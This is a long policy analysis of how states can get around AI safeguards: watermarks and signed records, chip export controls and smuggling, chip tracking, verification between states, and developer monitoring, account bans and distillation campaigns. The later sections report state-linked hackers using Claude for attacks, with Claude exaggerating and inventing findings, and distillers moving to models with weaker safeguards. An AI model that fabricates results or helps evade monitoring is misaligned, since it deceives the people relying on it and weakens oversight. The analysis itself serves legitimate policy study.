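The EU's code of practice recommends building the watermark into the model, according to the law firm PLMJ. This would help when people download a model and use it unchanged. A government with its own engineers could retrain the model to remove the watermark, and a company in that government's country may have no reason to add one.

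Criminals can download open-weight models too, so states have less of an advantage in evading watermarks than in stealing weights. Watermarks mostly catch people who use a commercial service and don't try to hide it, a large group that includes many spammers and cheating students.

Watermarking commercial fakes can make the remaining fakes more convincing. Suppose 9,000 genuine videos and 1,000 fakes are circulating. Commercial services made 900 of the fakes and watermarked them all, while a state made the other 100 without a watermark. Before anyone checks for a watermark, a video has a 10 per cent chance of being fake. Among the 9,100 videos without one, the chance is only 1.1 per cent. A sensible viewer would therefore trust these videos more, including the state's 100 fakes.

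### False marks and stolen signing keys

States can also gain by adding a label. If a government puts an AI watermark on genuine footage of its soldiers committing a crime, a detector will flag the footage as AI-generated. The government can then cite a neutral tool to dismiss the evidence. The ETH Zurich results covered imitating watermarks as well as removing them.

In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians gained support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as misinformation. The same claim mostly failed when voters could watch a video. A detector that wrongly labeled a real video as fake might make the claim more effective, though the experiments did not test this.

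If a company keeps its detector private, journalists and courts have to trust the company, but publishing it lets attackers study it and check their work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) favour detection tools that any third party can build and that ideally run on the user's own device. Such tools are better for the public, but they give a state's engineers more to examine.

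The main danger with signed records is that a state obtains the signing key. It could steal the key, recruit someone with access to it, or order a company to sign a false file. States have used stolen company keys before. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, carried signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. China denied involvement.

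In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture that wasn't authentic. Revocation limits the damage once someone finds the problem, but a state that had secretly copied a signing key would use it rarely to avoid detection.

The mathematics behind the signatures may also be less secure than it was. The C2PA standard allows signatures based on P-256, the elliptic curve that was the subject of unconfirmed reports in late 2026. If a state could break that curve, it could forge these signatures without stealing a signing key.

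Even a perfectly secure signature proves only who signed a file. A state broadcaster can sign a staged or misleading video with its own key, and the signature will pass every check.

### What the labelling laws require

The European Union, China and California all require some AI companies to label content, but their rules treat public bodies differently.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling measures | California AI Transparency Act |
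|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to add marks | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment postponed it |
| Whom it binds | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems, including public authorities | Companies that provide AI content services, and platforms that distribute the content | Suppliers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users |
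| Main duties | Marks that software can read, detection tools, and visible labels on deepfakes and some text | Visible labels and hidden metadata | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free detection tool |
| Public bodies | Exempt for military, defence, national security and authorised police work | No general exemption, but an agency's internal system probably falls outside | No special exemption, but an agency's own system would rarely have enough users |

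The European rules have the widest formal scope. According to the European Commission, Article 50 binds public authorities that supply or use AI. It also binds organisations abroad that expect people in the EU to see their content, for example because they post a deepfake on the open internet.

*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. An influence campaign therefore has a stronger claim to exemption if it clearly belongs to an army or intelligence service. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, so the limits of the exclusion are uncertain.

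Police have a separate exemption. If the law authorises it, an AI undercover agent doesn't have to reveal that it is an AI, and investigators may use unlabelled deepfakes. Other public authorities can also use this exemption when lawfully investigating crimes.

Anyone can use some of the gaps in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, not only states. The article covers complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but a developer that releases only a model does not have to mark its output. Source code does not need a mark either. AI-written text on public affairs does not need a visible label if a person has checked its facts and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper or state news agency with human editors could therefore publish AI-written articles without labels.

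The EU requires marks to withstand deliberate attacks only as far as is technically feasible, and companies may take the cost into account. It therefore doesn't require the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. That is a serious deterrent for a company, but a foreign intelligence service has no turnover and is unlikely to pay a fine.

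Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which calls for suppliers to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has also signed, although it refused to sign the EU's earlier code on general-purpose AI.

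China's measures forbid people to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels. They also let a user ask for content without a visible label if the company keeps a record of the request for at least six months. Since the government can demand these records, it can trace citizens' content more easily than citizens can trace the government's. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, companies should not process information about the creator when they mark content.

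### State influence campaigns

Public evidence suggests that influence campaigns often fail for reasons unrelated to labels. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. None seemed to have gained much of an audience through AI. The *New York Times* later reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the Israeli campaign, which the ministry denied.

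The United States has run such campaigns as well. In 2022 Meta linked a network of fake accounts to people associated with the US military. Researchers at Graphika and Stanford found that most of the network's posts and tweets received no more than a handful of likes or shares. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had run a secret campaign in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine.

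The five campaigns in OpenAI's report used a commercial American service even though the governments behind some of them could have run their own models. Watermarks might therefore catch some state propaganda, because the people who produce it also like convenient tools. But many of their posts are short comments, and watermarks are hardest to detect in short texts.

AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with links to Russia that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as before. But a campaign still needs people to see its articles, and it can mislead them without AI by using old footage and false captions. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections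 in 2024.

This evidence is limited because models have improved greatly since 2024, especially at video, and because researchers can study only detected campaigns. It supports the view that unlabelled state content has rarely been decisive so far, but it is a poor guide to what a skilled intelligence service could do now.

Labels matter most when people have only a few hours to judge one important recording, such as on the eve of an election or during a war. In March 2022, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Zelensky quickly answered with a real video, and few people believed the crude fake. If a more convincing one appeared today, a signed record could help newsrooms confirm that the reply came from the president's office, whatever model the attacker had used.

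Labelling honest content therefore has value even if no hostile state ever labels its own. It works best for governments, news agencies and companies, which can protect their signing keys and want people to know who they are. A witness who secretly films a crime by soldiers may have good reason not to sign the video, so investigators should not treat a missing signature as evidence that the recording is fake.

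## Export controls, chip tracking and checks on computing power

Developers who protect model weights most hope to avoid attack by a state, whereas American controls on AI chips target states, mainly China, from the outset. These controls can deny a state a capability, delay it or make it more expensive, but a rich government can pay the extra cost.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, but a country that wants to train leading models needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and each one has to get past export controls. The controls can therefore miss many chips and still leave the country with fewer than it wants.

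### The rules in December 2026

The US government grades AI chips mainly by "total processing performance". This score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 and H200 score about 15,800, and its newer Blackwell-generation B200 scores about 36,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a threshold of 21,000 for sales to China and a separate limit on memory speed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further rule, which took effect on 19 November.

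| Sale | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class and weaker chips to users in China | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Stronger chips, such as Blackwell, to users in China | Licence normally refused |
| Restricted chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Licence normally refused |
| Chips for any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies | Licence needed since November 2026 |
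| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence needed since November 2026, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States |

The third rule dates from 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated it in May.

The United States has largely replaced its ban on selling H200 chips to China with a charge on sales. It takes 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Sales to China also can't exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to American customers, but IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this rule could still permit up to a million chips.

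The other conditions vary in how well they would work against a state. An American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country, and no foreign government can easily prevent that testing. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese buyer will screen out prohibited remote users, but that screening takes place in China, where the law requires companies to support intelligence work.

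Congress may soon tighten the rules. Congressional leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so the government could no longer make exceptions. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

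### How many chips evade the controls

The best-known early estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training that year. The range is wide because the researchers extrapolated from known cases, such as a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. They also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China.

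A newer estimate, from the research organisation Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million more through legal imports and its own production.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's AI computing power |
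|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 57% |

China legally bought H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier rules. A million legal H200s would add more computing power than the median estimate for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025.

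The two smuggling estimates are not fully independent, because the CNAS model inspired part of Epoch AI's. The largest unknown is how much smuggling escapes notice. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. If every allegation were true, the total would be between 375,000 and 3 million.

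Customs records offer another way to check for smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record trade differently, so the gap isn't proof of smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report data showing more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, or 750,000 to a million chips if each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.5 to 2 kilowatts.

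### Who smuggles them

Most known smugglers appear to want money. Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reported that Ting-Wei Sun admitted a role in a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another indictment in October against a technology company's owner. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabelled goods, transit through South-East Asia and companies that looked legitimate.

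Prosecution is a penalty barrier that works on people whom American courts can reach. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the resellers there are companies that the state tolerates. Epoch AI estimates that they charge up to twice the manufacturer's price. A cluster that would cost an American company $3 billion could cost a Chinese buyer $6 billion, which might stop a start-up but not a government that treats AI as a national priority.

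The Bureau of Industry and Security also has little money to enforce export controls. CNAS calculated that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases were probably more than double what the bureau spent on enforcement in a year.

It is unclear how far the Chinese government directs the trade. CNAS (2023) thought that independent entrepreneurs drove it more than state-backed networks did, but expected larger and more organised efforts later. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that some chips have reached institutions on American blacklists, but this does not show who arranged the purchases.

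The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly proved where the other roughly 50,000 went. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) relays a view from CNN's reporting that Megaspeed looks like part of a "Chinese state-sponsored network".

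In December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about these sales and about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The US government reportedly suspects the former Megaspeed executive of spying for China (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Huang said that he had not believed the executive was spying, had never given the executive confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He had earlier conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

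A seller that relies on due diligence will struggle to detect a front company run by a state. Checks can reveal that a commercial smuggler has sparse financial records and no data centre, but a state can pay for a real data centre with real customers and divert only some of the chips.

Buyers can also evade export controls without smuggling finished goods. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, allegedly used front companies to buy more than two million chips from TSMC. That would be several times CNAS's estimate of the number smuggled in 2024, though Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's.

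### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent restricted chips that stay in another country. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of them are available to rent.

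The November rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-owned companies with chips whose scores add up to more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at a typical 40 per cent of their top speed, that many H100s would need more than two years to repeat the training of GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use but makes training a leading model slow. It hinders running finished models much less, because a company can spread that work over many unconnected sites.

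Enforcing the threshold requires cloud companies to know who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without identity checks the US government can't tell how China is using rented chips or evading existing rules. A check of documents and ownership would stop a company that opens an account through a subsidiary, but a state could pass it by setting up a business in a third country with local directors and a genuine payment history. The rule also covers only exporters who have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and a well-run front company would hide that use from them.

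Renting chips through the cloud suits a state less well than owning them. The cloud company can cut off a state customer it discovers, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working. The host government may also be able to make the cloud company reveal what the customer does, so a Chinese weapons laboratory would have good reason to avoid an American cloud. A state-tolerated company that wants to train a commercial chatbot has less to hide, so renting is mainly a way for firms to get around the controls.

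### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

If sellers could check where chips are after delivery, they would notice missing ones much sooner. One method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The computer measures the time between question and answer.

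Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer's signal within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the computer. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a computer in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, nothing can make a chip look closer than it is, though network delays can make it look farther away.

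This is a hard limit, but it proves only that the machine holding the key is nearby. If someone extracted the key from a chip, another machine could answer in its place. The check is therefore only as strong as the chip's protection against someone with physical access to it.

A smuggler can also leave a chip disconnected. The chip would keep working, but its failure to respond would show which chip was missing and who had bought it. CNAS recommends requiring owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China before they can import more. This could work well on a cloud company that wants to keep buying, and it might have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's early. But a state that has already collected the chips it needs would lose only its front company.

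The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills before Congress, would require manufacturers to track chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the US chip industry's association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. Nvidia has since introduced anti-smuggling software called Fleet Intelligence, though Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

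CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes a less technical approach that uses certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital shipping records. These measures would make forged paperwork harder to use, but would do little to stop a buyer from diverting chips after a proper delivery.

Foreign customers have reason to worry about what else a tracking feature might do. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. A buyer in Europe or India might also ask whether a future US government could use such a feature during a trade dispute.

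### Chips that restrict their own use

Some proposals would do more than track a chip's location. A 2024 RAND study of hardware controls examined chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new signed licence, and chips that can exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of others. The first design would let a seller disable smuggled chips by withholding licences. The second would make it hard to combine many small purchases into a large training cluster.

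The designers of such features plan separately for smugglers and state laboratories. A smuggler needs to resell working chips at a profit, so even a modest obstacle can make the business unprofitable. A state laboratory can take dozens of chips apart, destroy most of them and spend years looking for a weakness. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers also distinguish owners who will cheat only if they can do it secretly from those who don't care whether they are caught.

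The cost of defeating a restriction depends on how many chips the attacker wants to use and whether each chip needs separate work. Suppose finding a weakness costs $50 million, and a chip costs about $30,000.

| Chips the attacker wants to use | Cost per chip if one discovery unlocks them all | Cost per chip if each also needs $5,000 of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500,000 | $505,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
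| 100,000 | $500 | $5,500 |

A small smuggler would give up whether the chips shared a weakness that was expensive to find or each had to be unlocked separately. A state that wants 100,000 chips could easily pay to find a shared weakness, and could pass the discovery on to its companies. Designers therefore try to give every chip its own secrets. If unlocking each chip took two days of skilled work, 100,000 chips would occupy about 900 technicians for a year. A state could still afford this, but the work would be slow and hard to keep secret, and the chips would be a year older when they were ready.

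Designers also propose seals and sensors that show whether anyone has opened a chip, but an inspector has to check them. If a company has secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who asks to see 100 at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The same sample would probably miss a diversion of only ten, just as it would probably miss a few altered chips in a delivery. Random inspections therefore suit a control on quantity, because they catch the large diversions that matter most.

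Tamper evidence and inspection don't help if inspectors cannot enter the laboratory where the chips are. American officials need the Chinese government's agreement to check a site in China, and smuggled chips are at undeclared sites. If a state already has the chips and doesn't mind others knowing, the restriction has to survive physical attack on its own. Academic researchers' cheap attacks on confidential computing suggest that current chips would not, so for now these restrictions would probably only delay a state. A delay of three or four years would still be valuable, because by then the chips would be well behind the newest ones.

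### Agreements between states

If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would have to verify that the others complied. The monitored state, which could be the United States as easily as China, would own the buildings, employ the staff and control the roads and power lines.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

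| Layer | What it could reveal | What a cheating host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What work a chip has done | Study the chips for years, or use chips without the features |
| Monitoring devices on the network | Data passing between chips | Interfere with the devices, or use an undeclared site |
| Sensors that measure physical signs such as power use | Whether activity matches the declared work | Disguise one kind of work as another |
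| Programmes for whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Threaten staff and their families |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | Coach the staff or choose who appears |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and secret plans | Hide the site and its suppliers |

National intelligence works best against a host country that cheats, because it doesn't need the host's permission. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed an Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Fordow that their intelligence services had found. A large AI data centre is also hard to hide, since 100,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each would use as much electricity as a small city. But intelligence that locates a data centre may not show what its computers are doing.

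Inspectors can answer that question at declared sites with monitoring devices and sensors, provided they install the equipment, guard it and return without notice. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Each could inspect a random sample of the other's devices and then destroy the sample, so that neither could plant a hidden function without risking discovery.

Insiders have exposed violations that nothing else revealed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, but the case also shows that a state can keep thousands of employees quiet for years.

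Six layers provide much less protection if one host can defeat several of them at once. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, at least one would do so 88 per cent of the time. A secret site would avoid the first three layers, and a government that frightened its staff could disable the next two. Only intelligence would then remain, and the chance of detection would fall to 30 per cent.

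Countries and companies also have honest reasons to resist inspection. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover among United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty, partly because inspections might expose its companies' secrets and its defensive research. AI companies would raise the same objection, since an inspector who can examine a training run could also learn how to copy it.

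Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with large-scale rules, but that many of the technologies needed remain unbuilt or untested. They also want protections against governments that might abuse these technologies. A limit based on computing power would need regular revision because better methods keep reducing the computing power required for a given ability.

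### Whether controls slowed China or helped its chipmakers

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that export controls work because China can't replace what it is denied. Controls on manufacturing equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, several years behind TSMC. CFR calculated that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

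Chinese developers have behaved as if the shortage is real. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, and only two had used Chinese chips for training. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smugglers' prices also suggest that buyers see no good substitute.

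SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic than CFR about Chinese supply. It judged that Chinese factories were on track to meet large domestic demand for the processors in AI chips. A finished AI chip also needs fast memory, which China has struggled to make in quantity, so both assessments could be right for now. If Chinese memory makers catch up, CFR's figures will become much less reliable.

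Nvidia's Huang argues that export restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

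Huang's argument is plausible for chip sales, because a customer who can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to put up with Huawei's weaker software. It is less convincing for manufacturing equipment, where the controls hold Huawei back directly. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again. The Chinese government would therefore probably have supported Huawei even without the controls, though Chinese companies might have felt less urgency.

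The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. In the British government's hacking tests, two of them trailed the best closed models by only a few months. No one can observe how small the gap would be if China had been free to buy chips. Distillation and clever engineering may have made up for some of the missing chips.

A national chip shortage also hurts companies more than the state. If China has two million H100-equivalents, its government can give 100,000 of them to a military or intelligence laboratory and leave everyone else to share the rest. Export controls can make China's AI industry smaller and slower, but they are unlikely to deny computing power to the few projects its government wants most.

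## Monitoring of users, identity checks and account bans

Export controls limit how many chips a country can own, but a foreign government can use a leading model on the developer's computers, like any other customer. Developers therefore monitor how people use their models and try to remove those who misuse them.

### How developers watch for misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes how the company monitors users and bans accounts. Besides its classifiers, Anthropic runs software that looks for irregular activity, such as many accounts behaving alike. Investigators then try to trace linked accounts to one organisation so they can act against them all together. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the safeguards and, where appropriate, tell the authorities and other companies.

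| Measure | Kind of barrier | Why it may fail against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking dangerous requests | Price: getting past a classifier takes time and skill | It can assign specialists to the task |
| Making answers less useful to copy | Price: each answer is worth less | A hacking team may need only a few good answers |
| Banning accounts | Penalty for someone who can't return, price for someone who can | It can pay for new accounts or switch to another model |
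| Checking identity | Price: a convincing false identity costs money | It issues identity documents |
| Reporting to the authorities | Penalty: the user may face arrest | Its officers work where foreign police can't reach them |
| Publishing the case | Penalty: exposure | It can deny involvement |

A ban harms a business that depends on its account far more than it harms someone who can quickly replace the account.

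Classifiers also work best against the attackers their designers planned for. Anthropic's biological classifier is designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. In two cases in the report, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic wrote that it intended this, because the same research can lead to new painkillers. It banned the accounts in May 2026 because the users were in countries it doesn't serve, not because of what they had asked.

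### The distillation campaigns

The largest public test of monitoring involves companies that copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The US government's main account of this copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and wrote that the companies' government was likely aware of it.

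Anthropic published more detailed figures in the same month. It accused seven companies of distilling Claude: Xiaomi, SenseTime and all of those in the advisory except StepFun. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer, and the daily averages assume that the campaigns ran throughout the period given.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
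| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no totals for MiniMax or SenseTime. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which a ban on SenseTime's own accounts would not prevent.

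Some of these exchanges may not have been training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of these relayed exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research systems. The totals are therefore a better measure of how much the companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it.

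The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after the original R1 came out, so the list can't be right for that version. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's government rejects the accusations. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The American agencies and Anthropic also call distillation legitimate in general, but they object to companies doing it covertly, on a huge scale and against the terms of use. An unauthorised user can break those terms without breaking any Chinese law, so the Chinese government may see nothing to prosecute. It has almost certainly known about the accusations since September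 at the latest.

Sources also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but it doesn't show how well the same models would have done without Claude. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in attributing its rivals' success to distillation, and those rivals have an interest in denying it.

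### What the bans achieved

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. Traffic like that is easier to notice than a few people asking careful questions. Anthropic noticed it and banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

A rough calculation shows why the ban had so little effect. If each account cost $100 to replace, replacing 5,000 would cost $500,000, or about a third of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges. Ten such bans would cost $5 million, or about three cents per exchange. That is still far below the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost.

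Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up after Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A barrier that makes copying more expensive should affect a state-tolerated company in this way. But the safeguards protected only Fable, so American developers as a group would gain much more if all their models had equally strong ones.

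The NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data even from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious activity, which would make it harder for distillers to move from one developer to another. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could be a stronger barrier than a ban because it would reduce the value of every exchange, while a ban only adds the one-off cost of a new account. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

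Penalties might still deter some of these companies. Alibaba does business and raises money abroad, so foreign courts and regulators can punish it in more ways than they can punish a start-up that operates mainly in China. The same penalties would do little to deter an intelligence service.

### What monitoring caught of state-linked hacking

Anthropic disclosed the first widely discussed case in November 2025. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, Quartz reported. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

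Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it found them. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after the group had succeeded against a small number of targets. Claude exaggerated some of its findings and invented others, so the hackers still had to check its work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic published no technical traces they could use to check its claims.

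The report of September 2026 does include such traces for several cases. The most serious involved a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds operation. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Claude helped to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and when security products recognised the operator's tools, AI agents rebuilt them. Defenders normally create work for attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which then have to be replaced. Automating the replacement weakens this defence, which does not depend on AI companies.

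Anthropic banned the operator only after much of this data had been taken. It had better evidence of the operator's methods than most victims could have collected, because it could see the operator's requests. But a ban removes only one of the operator's tools, and Anthropic can't see what the operator did after the ban.

A group in Hunan, China, shows how hard it can be to tell who is behind an operation. It targeted about 50 organisations and used Claude to search for unknown software flaws, finding more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Two members were undergraduates, one of them applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group gathered material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be odd if it was working for the Chinese government. Anthropic concluded that an operation's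 sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

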